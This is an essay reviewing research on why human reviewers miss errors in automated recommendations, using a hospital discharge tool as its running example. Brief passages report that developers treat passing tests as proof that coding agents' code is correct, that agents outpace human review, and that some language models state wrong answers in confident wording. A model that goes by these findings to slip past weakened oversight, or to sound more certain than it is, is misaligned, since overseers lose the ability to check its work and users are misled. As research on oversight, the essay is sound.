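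The 29 students moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Students with the full tree had rated the battery the most common cause, but when the battery, fuel system and engine were missing, students still moved only 28% of the missing share to "all other problems".

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive" as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree, although the groups of mechanics were too small for a firm comparison. Still, the mechanics left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for, even though they repaired ignition systems for a living.

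The expected shares come from the answers of other people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. Naming a branch may lead people to overrate it. If so, the answers to the shorter trees were less wrong than they look. The experiment shows that people's judgements change with the list in front of them, but it doesn't show which list produces the better estimate.

A second study found the same pattern. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. The equivalent on the ward would be a nurse who concludes from a short list of risks that patient A is safer.

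### Why people leave the gap unfilled

At least three explanations are possible. The missing causes may not come to mind, which psychologists call an availability problem. People may also think of a cause but assign it to a remaining branch, as someone might count a loose cable as a battery fault. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, which would make a low estimate for "all other problems" reasonable.

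Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately examined which causes people could generate and how they sorted them into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguous categories added to the problem. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, though people had clear expectations about what a credible tree should look like.

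This weakens the case for a simple fix, such as a line on the discharge screen saying that the tool does not consider everything. The line might help a nurse who wrongly assumes the designers covered all the risks. It does much less for one who accepts that the list is incomplete but cannot think what is missing, and the students had a similar warning. The child-protection teams in Colorado had more useful information, since they knew specifically that their score left out the current allegation.

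In the experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject made better estimates but still allowed too little for missing causes. People who knew less seemed to judge by how easily causes came to mind, and those who knew more by the causes they recalled.

Asking people to think harder can therefore backfire. Those who had to list more causes gave less to "all other problems" than those who had to list fewer, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that other causes were uncommon. A new nurse asked for ten reasons against a discharge might run out after four and feel reassured.

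*Support Theory* (1994) gives a broader account of how descriptions affect judgements of probability. People judge a possibility more likely when it is split into its components, and less likely when the alternative is split up. So the nurse would probably give a higher figure for "A falls on the stairs, runs out of food or cannot collect medicines" than for "something goes wrong at home". Her screen has the opposite effect because it lists the reasons for discharge separately but leaves the reasons against as one vague possibility. However, splitting up a risk raises the estimate even when it was not too low before, so prompts that name missing information could also cause needless worry.

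The nurse cannot count on feeling doubt when she has missed something, either. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. In the first experiment, answers given at odds of 100 to 1 were correct only 73% of the time. Thirty per cent of the participants gave odds above 50 to 1 to the false claim that homicide was more common than suicide. Slovic and colleagues think people often do not realise how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are. The nurse may likewise feel sure about A's discharge because every fact she has considered supports it.

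The fault-tree task was easier than the nurse's in one respect. People had to put a number on "all other problems", which at least reminded them that other problems existed, whereas the nurse only has to approve the recommendation on the discharge screen. But she can see the patient, and watching A struggle to get out of a chair might make her think of the stairs.

### Products with facts missing

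Consumer researchers have studied a similar failure, which they call omission neglect. From the early 1990s, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues gave people short product descriptions that left out important features. People who read a few favourable facts often formed strong opinions anyway. They tended to be more cautious if they knew that type of product well, or if they saw the description next to a fuller one that showed what was missing.

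Comparing descriptions can reveal a missing item only if some of them include it. The discharge tool leaves out help at home for every patient, so the nurse could compare A's entry with B's line by line and find them equally complete. If the ward recorded "carer at home" for even some patients, she might notice a blank in A's entry.

A nurse sending a frail patient home has far more reason to be careful than the participants in these studies, who had little at stake. But she may still miss something the recommendation leaves out, because she could put the extra effort into checking the facts on the screen.

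### When the measure replaces the goal

Reviewers can also lose sight of the goal. Companies translate their strategies into performance measures, such as a survey score that stands in for customer satisfaction. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use the term surrogation for when managers act as though the measure were the thing it represents. They explain it as a form of attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one.

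The nurse has to judge whether patient A is ready to go home, which is harder than working out how many bed-days the discharge would free. If she drifts into answering the easier question, she can check the recommendation conscientiously and never ask whether the patient has a carer, because having no carer does not change the three bed-days.

In two experiments on pay, Choi and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that surrogation was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when it depended on several. One plausible reason is that several measures will sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

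Surrogation is different from gaming a target. A manager who games the target sends patients home early for a bonus, knowing that some are not ready, while one who has come to think of bed-days as the purpose of discharge planning does not notice the problem. The discharges would look the same from outside, and pay also gives people a reason to game the target, so behaviour alone is ambiguous evidence of surrogation.

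The same three researchers qualified their result in a 2013 follow-up, in which managers who had helped to choose a strategy were less prone to surrogation. Nurses who review a tool's recommendations have often had no say in what it optimises, so this finding is not encouraging for hospitals. However, both papers are about managers pursuing a strategy, not people reviewing recommendations. Adding measures would also help patient A only if one of them reflected what happens at home. Readmissions would to some extent, but average length of stay would not.

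Some software developers show what looks like surrogation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. METR's study of maintainers suggests that passing tests are a poor guarantee.

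Dhanorkar and colleagues say that developers chose efficient oversight over perfect oversight. This suggests that the developers took a shortcut deliberately and may still have known that tests can miss things. The interviews also cannot measure how many faults got through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

### Rare failures

Most recommendations are sound, so a reviewer gets used to approving them. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In their laboratory task, modelled on airport baggage screening, volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

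Missing more of the rare cases can be a sensible response to the odds. Imagine a reviewer who forms an impression of how suspicious each recommendation is. Her impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound recommendations and on 3 for bad ones. She flags every recommendation above some cut-off c. If p is the proportion of recommendations that are bad, she will make the fewest mistakes with

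c = 1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3

When half of the recommendations are bad, the best cut-off is 1.5 and the reviewer misses about 7% of the bad ones. When only 1% are bad, the best cut-off rises to about 3.03 and she misses about 51% of them. In 1,000 recommendations with ten bad ones, she would then miss about five and raise about one false alarm. With a cut-off of 1.5, she would miss fewer than one on average but raise about 66 false alarms.

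This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. If approving a bad discharge is 20 times worse than questioning a sound one, the best cut-off falls to about 2.03, and the nurse misses about 17% of bad discharges. Nurses who hear complaints about every delayed discharge, and seldom learn what happened to the patients who went home, will probably set their cut-off too high.

Researchers disagree about how much of the laboratory effect is a real failure to see the target. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer and found that most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had often pressed the wrong key out of habit. The same year, Wolfe and colleagues reported that the effect persisted in a harder search even when people could correct their answers.

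Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to radiologists' ordinary screening lists, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer.

People reviewing recommendations probably also expect nothing to be wrong. But the radiologists knew they were looking for cancer, while the nurse does not know to look for a missing carer. Planting failures to make them more common may therefore work better for kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. Rarity also limits what the nurse can learn from experience. If half of early discharges failed because nobody was at home, nurses would soon start asking about it, but if only one in a hundred did, a nurse might work for months without hearing of a case.

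### Volume and time

Some reviewers have almost no time for each case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a system that flagged claims for rejection to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. If the figure is even roughly right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, let alone considered what was missing from them.

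*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents generate plans and actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that repeated requests for permission can lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper and does not establish how quickly users get worse at catching problems as the number of approvals rises.

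Mitchell and colleagues also argue that prolonged use of automation erodes the skills needed to oversee it. A nurse who plans a discharge herself has to work out how the patient will manage at home. If she only reviews recommendations, she can skip that thinking. A nurse who trained with the tool may never have learned to do it. Cheng and Chouldechova's evidence from the child-abuse hotline is more reassuring, but it covers only errors in the score.

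More time would help with some failures more than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for human oversight, includes available time among the organisational factors that matter, but it also says that catching errors depends on how detectable they are. With another two minutes, the nurse would be more likely to catch a score error. In patient A's case, she might spend those minutes confirming the three bed-days and never think about A's home.

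Even a nurse who knows that home circumstances matter may not consider them every time. Suppose that considering them takes three minutes per patient, and that one recommended discharge in 50 would fail for lack of a carer. She would spend 150 minutes, on average, for each such patient she found. The hospital might think that well worth it to prevent a serious fall. But if she has 30 discharges to review before noon, the extra checks will take an hour and a half, and slightly more than half the time none of the 30 patients will have the problem.

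## When reviewers defer to the system

Suppose the nurse has noticed that patient A lives alone and understands why it matters. She still has to decide whether this outweighs a recommendation from a system that is usually right, and then act on her decision. A reviewer can fail at either step even with all the evidence in front of her.

Experiments on these steps usually give people a wrong recommendation and enough information to see the mistake. The researchers then vary one thing, such as who supposedly made the recommendation, and measure how many people correct the mistake. Most of these experiments use score errors because they need a right answer to check people's responses against.

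### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 practising teachers in Greece. Each teacher read one piece of student work in their own subject, with a list saying which of its five answers were correct. The work came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

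The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from fair mark, colleague label | Average distance from fair mark, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

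Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure is a 22% larger gap, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The adjustment accounts for factors such as the teachers' age, education and county. The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%.

This effect is fairly small and comes on top of a large one. Even when the harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, teachers ended up 1.4 points away from a mark they could have worked out by counting correct answers. Goulas and colleagues say that teachers anchored strongly on the suggestion, whether harsh or lenient. That seems likely, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the 1.4 points may reflect teachers' own views about what four correct answers out of five deserve.

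The AI label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both groups together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. Teachers also stayed further from the fair mark when the suggestion was lenient, so the lack of a detectable label effect doesn't mean they corrected lenient marks well.

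All of these were score errors, since the mark was wrong by the marking scheme's own standard. In comments at the end of the survey, some teachers did raise considerations that a marking system would leave out, including illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to grade a girl from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if the school held her back. Three in four of the comments that expressed reservations about AI marking were about such moral or personal matters. But the exercise included nothing about the student's life, so the experiment cannot show whether teachers would override an AI's mark because of such facts.

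### Does a strict machine seem more competent?

Teachers trust a harsh AI more readily than a lenient one. Megalokonomou attributes this to teachers taking harshness as a sign of ability. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," she says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

After marking the work, teachers rated whoever had suggested the mark on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent and how understandable the reasoning was. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the AI label's effect each rating accounted for. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately.

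This explanation has two problems. First, a teacher who had just let a 5 stand might justify the decision by rating the grader as able, in which case the rating would be a result of deferring, not a cause. Second, teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague for both harsh and lenient marks, though the difference was smaller for harsh ones. The smaller difference might help explain why the AI label hurt only in the harsh case, but it does not explain why teachers deferred more to a grader they thought less able.

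Megalokonomou called this mismatch the study's most surprising result (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). One possible reason is that teachers think of software as applying fixed rules. They can attribute a colleague's harsh mark to a bad mood or tiredness, but not a machine's, so even a teacher who dislikes the machine may still suspect that the mark is justified. This is a guess that the experiment did not test.

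The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In each of these groups, it widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.44 to 0.53 points. It had little detectable effect on teachers who were older, had no postgraduate degree, taught science or felt less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that the estimates for some of these groups overlap. This evidence does not justify choosing reviewers by age, but schools have no reason to assume that their keenest users of AI will be the best at checking it.

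### When correcting takes more work

Overriding a recommendation usually takes more effort than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a little extra typing would deter people from overriding. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves but presented them as taken from the tables by an AI. Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, in which four figures were wrong and three were right.

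The researchers randomly required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. An analysis that controlled for other differences found no change in accuracy. The typing seems to have made people less willing to object without making them any worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. That would still be a problem on a hospital ward, where missing a dangerous discharge does more harm than questioning a safe one.

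Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more figures, both correct and wrong, and were more accurate overall.

However, the test favoured sceptics because more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong figures and 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 65% and 25%. With four wrong figures and three right ones, the sceptic gets slightly more answers right on average, 4.95 to 4.85. If only five figures in 100 are wrong, the sceptic gets about 66 right and the enthusiast about 75. The sceptic catches more errors but also rejects many more sound figures. The researchers also did not assign people their attitudes, so making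 an enthusiast more sceptical might not make her a better checker.

This result need not conflict with the Greek experiment, in which teachers distrusted AI and deferred to it anyway, because the two studies made different comparisons. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, all of whom believed that an AI had produced the figures. The Greek researchers compared responses to an AI's mark with responses to the same mark from a person. Sceptics may check an AI more carefully than enthusiasts do and still find its verdict harder to dismiss than a colleague's.

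A bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but it was a weak incentive: £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee, and only for the most accurate 10% of participants. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong were no better at catching later errors than those whose first three were all right.

The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of typos, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting a company's emissions, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. The experiment used so few tables that one confusing table could account for much of this difference.

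Every wrong figure was a score error, but the rule-based errors resemble unmeasured failures in one way. The figure may be in the table, and a reviewer will object only if she asks whether it is the right thing to count. The results don't prove that people deferred to the AI in the other 69% of cases, because the study had no group that worked without suggestions. People might have made the same mistakes on their own.

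### Choosing between equally good candidates

Bias in hiring is harder for a reviewer to see than a wrong number, because every candidate the system recommends may be well qualified. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied this in a simulation where 528 people in the United States chose candidates to interview for 16 jobs. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three.

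Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone picked him. In the remaining trials, the three men picked therefore always included two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had two.

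Participants first chose without AI recommendations. In later trials, the supposed AI favoured neither group, favoured one moderately, or recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers ran CVs through three real language models to set a realistic level of moderate bias.

| AI recommendations | Chose mostly white candidates, high-paid jobs | Chose mostly white candidates, low-paid jobs |
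|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white candidate and one other | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

These figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. The study's best-known result, that people followed the AI's preference about 90% of the time, is for high-paid jobs and the most extreme bias. People favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did when its bias was moderate, and followed its preference slightly less than all of the time when its bias was extreme.

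In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead researcher Kyra Wilson said that people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". But participants could hardly have recognised even the extreme bias from a single set of recommendations. Two of the six ways to choose two candidates from four produce a pair from the same group, so an unbiased system that picked at random would recommend two men from one group a third of the time. A manager would have to compare many decisions to see the bias, and each participant made only four.

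The candidates were also about equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation as a tiebreaker without ignoring any evidence. The 90% figure therefore does not measure how often people would follow an AI when they had good reasons to disagree.

The result is still serious, because the AI's bias passed through human review almost unchanged. Of the experiments with a suggested answer, this is also one of the closest to an unmeasured failure, because each recommendation was sound on qualifications and the problem was fairness between groups. The participants mostly failed at the earlier steps, though, because they had no record of the system's past recommendations and so lacked the information they needed to judge it wrong.

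Wilson and colleagues found that some people shifted their choices towards the AI's recommendations even though they called them poor. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without AI. Before the hiring task, the researchers gave some participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people associate racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

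In an exploratory analysis, neither previous hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a detectable difference to people's choices. The participants came from a general online platform, so the study cannot show how professional recruiters would do.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors may keep trusting an AI even after the results contradict it, despite their years of training. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and her colleagues, in which an AI misclassified patients' sensitivity to a treatment. Doctors continued to trust the classifications despite evidence to the contrary. In the second experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, but the doctors still did not realise it was useless. They did about as badly as members of the public had in an earlier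 study. The AI may not be the only cause of this error, since people also believe in useless treatments without AI advice.

Other research has found doctors making the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but background information that the AI lacked did. This gives reason to hope that reviewers will catch unmeasured failures, because the radiologists made good use of what only they knew.

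A doctor who relies on an AI exactly as much as she should can still be misled by its wrong advice, so following wrong advice is not always a sign of trusting the AI too much. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). So when they disagree, the AI is right about 69% of the time.

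If the doctor knows nothing else about the case, she should always accept the AI's advice. She would be right in 90 cases out of 100 instead of 80, though she would catch none of the AI's errors. An experiment that showed her only wrong advice would make this sensible policy look bad, because she would be wrong every time.

The same defence does not work for an unmeasured failure. The AI's 90% record is a reason to follow it only on what the record measures. The discharge tool might predict bed-days correctly 99 times out of 100, but it does not assess whether anyone can look after patient A, so its accuracy is not a good reason for the nurse to send him home.

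### When a wrong override costs extra

A reviewer may believe that a recommendation is probably wrong and still accept it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how this can happen. In the model, people suffer an extra personal loss if they override a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice may face public anger if the defendant commits another crime. An override might also trigger an audit, or the reviewer may feel worse about a mistake she could have avoided by following the recommendation.

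Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a sound one each do 1 unit of harm, and call the extra personal loss Δ. If p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, then:

- accepting it has an expected loss of p
- overriding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)(1 + Δ)

The reviewer overrides only if p > (1 − p)(1 + Δ), which rearranges to

p > (1 + Δ)/(2 + Δ)

With no extra loss (Δ = 0), she overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right, so the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 at Δ = 2 and 0.9 at Δ = 8. A reviewer with Δ = 2 who is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong will therefore accept it. She has judged it correctly but not overridden it, which is a failure at the fourth step.

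The same calculation works for patient A when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the nurse knows that he lives alone but thinks his daughter might be coming to stay. Sending him home gains the equivalent of 3 bed-days if the daughter comes and loses 2 if she doesn't. The nurse should keep him in hospital if the chance that nobody is coming is above 60%. Now suppose the nurse expects a complaint if she blocks a safe discharge, and dreads it as much as losing another 3 bed-days. Her threshold rises to 75%. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody is coming, she sends him home, even though this loses half a bed-day on average.

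McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a higher Δ never makes people follow recommendations less and never improves their decisions. In some settings, an organisation would do better to give no recommendation. One remedy they propose is for the algorithm to withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the reviewer can use her own information without a penalty for disagreeing. This would not help patient A, because the discharge tool predicts his bed-days with high certainty and cannot detect reasons to be uncertain about anything else.

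A reviewer who is certain of the right answer can ignore Δ, the extra loss she suffers only if she is wrong. But paperwork takes time even when she is right. A nurse who knows that nobody will be at home still has to fill in the override form. An organisation that wants more overrides may therefore need to shorten the form as well as promise not to punish honest mistakes.

The model may also overstate how often reviewers catch unmeasured failures, because it assumes that the reviewer feels the full harm of accepting a wrong recommendation. If patient A fell at home, the nurse might never hear about it. If she feels only half of that harm, her threshold in the simple version with Δ = 2 rises from 75% to about 86%. A hospital could partly correct this by telling nurses what happened to the patients they sent home.

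The model does not show how large Δ is in any real workplace, and it does not fit every experiment. A teacher who counted four correct answers could be sure that 5 was too low, and nobody would punish her for changing it. Perhaps many teachers glanced at the list without counting, or treated the mark as a matter of opinion. Either way, fear of a wrong override probably does not explain what they did.

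### Why workers in the field did better

The child-protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado probably did better partly because they heard about each case before they saw its score. The teachers saw the suggested mark along with the student's work, and the people checking emissions saw a proposed figure on the same screen as the table.

The workers also had more left to decide. A risk score of 12 out of 20 doesn't settle whether to investigate a family, so the worker still has to decide, whereas a reviewer can accept a mark of 5 as it is. The mandatory label at the Pennsylvania hotline, where researchers found a hint of automation bias, was closer to a ready-made decision.

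Strong private evidence probably helped as well. When a child makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, a worker can be confident that a low score is missing something. Under the model, fear of being wrong should then hardly affect her. The people choosing between equally qualified candidates had no comparable reason to disagree with the AI.

Checking may also have been easier for some of the field workers, who had the original records and knew how to read them. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes earlier research which found that people are more likely to overtrust automation when its output is harder to verify. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the teachers had the easiest check.

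The laboratory decisions also had no consequences for real children, students or job candidates. People may take more care when a mistake could hurt someone, but real workplaces add time pressure and fear of blame, which could make them defer more. Simulated decisions cannot show which effect is stronger.

The findings may differ partly because of how researchers measured success, since a hotline worker could depart from a wrong score without noticing the error. The laboratory studies had clear right answers, or recommendations assigned at random, so they could measure the response to an error more cleanly. But neither the marking experiment nor the emissions experiment had an unaided group, and in both, wrong recommendations were far more common than they would be in most workplaces.

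If the nurse reviewing patient A talked to him on the morning round and wondered then how he would manage at home, she is in much the same position as the hotline worker. If she first learns about him from a screen that already recommends discharge, she is closer to the teacher's position.

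## What confident wording and explanations do to review

Many systems show a confidence figure or a list of reasons with each recommendation, partly in the hope that reviewers will then know when to disagree. Suppose the hospital adds both to its discharge tool. Patient A's entry now reads "95% chance of no readmission within 30 days", with an explanation underneath. These additions give the nurse no information about his home.

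### What a 95% figure covers

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. If a tool predicts with 95% confidence that each of 1,000 patients will stay out of hospital, and about 950 do, it is calibrated at that level. Calibrated figures help a nurse with limited time choose which patients to look at harder, such as those with a figure of 60%.

But the figure is an average over all patients who look alike in the tool's data. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients live alone with no carer, and 23 of them are readmitted, compared with 27 of the other 900. That makes 50 readmissions, so 95% is right for the whole group, but patient A is one of the 100, and his risk is 23%, not 5%. A nurse who knows about his home should use the higher number, though nothing in the display would prompt her to.

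Readmission is also only a metric. If patient A spends two weeks stuck upstairs, eating badly, but never returns to hospital, the hospital will record a correct prediction. Better calibration of the tool would not change this.

The confidence of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has a similar limit. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers usually equate it with the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer relative to the other possible answers. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the four options to add up to 100%, so the total would be 100% even if the right answer were not among them.

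### How people respond to confident wording

Users of a language model normally see its words but not these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read models' explanations of their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

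The researchers then matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that low-probability answers came with doubtful language. People's estimates moved closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a worthwhile improvement for score errors. It would not help patient A, and might make things worse, because the tool's prediction about him has high confidence and the wording would therefore be firm.

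More recent work suggests that confident wording persuades people even when they have nothing else to judge by. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants a hard geography question and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the model about 65% of the time.

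Strong wording was an unreliable guide to accuracy. In a separate test on exam-style questions in five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 39% and 49% of those from two smaller models. These models date from 2024, and the wording of newer ones may match their accuracy better.

Hedging did not always have the intended effect either. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues also point out that people tend to rely on an answer with no expression of certainty even more than on an emphatic one. A discharge screen that reads only "Discharge today" is therefore not a neutral alternative to one that gives a confidence level.

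The participants in this study had almost no evidence of their own, whereas a reviewer usually has some. But even when people can judge the advice for themselves, the AI's stated certainty seems to affect how sure they feel. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at an average of about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Their confidence differed less between correct and incorrect advice, by about 0.14 points.

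Making a system sound less sure can reduce how often people accept its advice without helping them choose which advice to accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered confidence and acceptance but left accuracy unchanged. A warning that the AI is unsure is useful only if the reviewer can do better than the AI. In one example from the paper, displaying an AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

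The nurse could do better on patient A, but the tool will not report low confidence for him, and her own experience might mislead her too. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted an AI's advice more than its stated confidence did. On the ward, the nurse sees the tool keep getting bed-days right.

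### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

If confidence figures do not identify the bad recommendations, a hospital could warn its staff that the tool makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue as positive or negative for a fictional disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was wrong for the ten images with one particular 60-to-40 mix of colours and right for the rest. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

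In the first experiment, 175 students were divided into three groups: one was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one that 80% were correct, and one nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who never had the AI's help.

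| Experiment | Group | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The table covers only the type of image on which the AI was wrong, and the figures for the second experiment average two subgroups.

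Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The averages in their first experiment are consistent with this, but the difference between the groups given those two messages was not statistically significant. Only the students who heard "20% wrong" and those who heard nothing differed significantly, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

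The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. People with the AI's help made about eight times as many mistakes on these images as people without it. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still stopped people from carrying the AI's bias into their later, unaided decisions, because in that phase only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group without AI. But the warned group's error rate was still 15%, compared with 6% for the group without AI, and the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for lasting protection is thin.

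People followed the AI even though most knew it made errors. A person can know how often a system fails without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those with the AI's help, warned or not, said they had noticed errors. They put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. In the first experiment, the students who were told nothing about accuracy estimated the error rate best but made the most mistakes.

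The warnings did not appear to make participants reject good advice out of general suspicion. In the first experiment, participants did about equally well on the other images whether or not they had information about errors. But they could always see the right answer on the screen if they looked carefully at the cells, whereas a reviewer could not see patient A's missing carer that way.

### What an explanation leaves out

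An explanation of a recommendation usually shows which inputs affected it and by how much. For patient A, the tool might start from an average saving of 1.2 bed-days, add 1.1 because patients with his operation tend to stay a long time, and add 0.7 because his blood results are steady. These add up to the 3.0 shown on the screen.

The explanation looks complete because the parts add up, and it does fully account for the tool's calculation. But the tool has no data on carers, so the missing carer does not appear in the list, even as a zero. A nurse would have to think of the omission herself, and the people who saw shortened fault trees mostly failed to think of what was missing.

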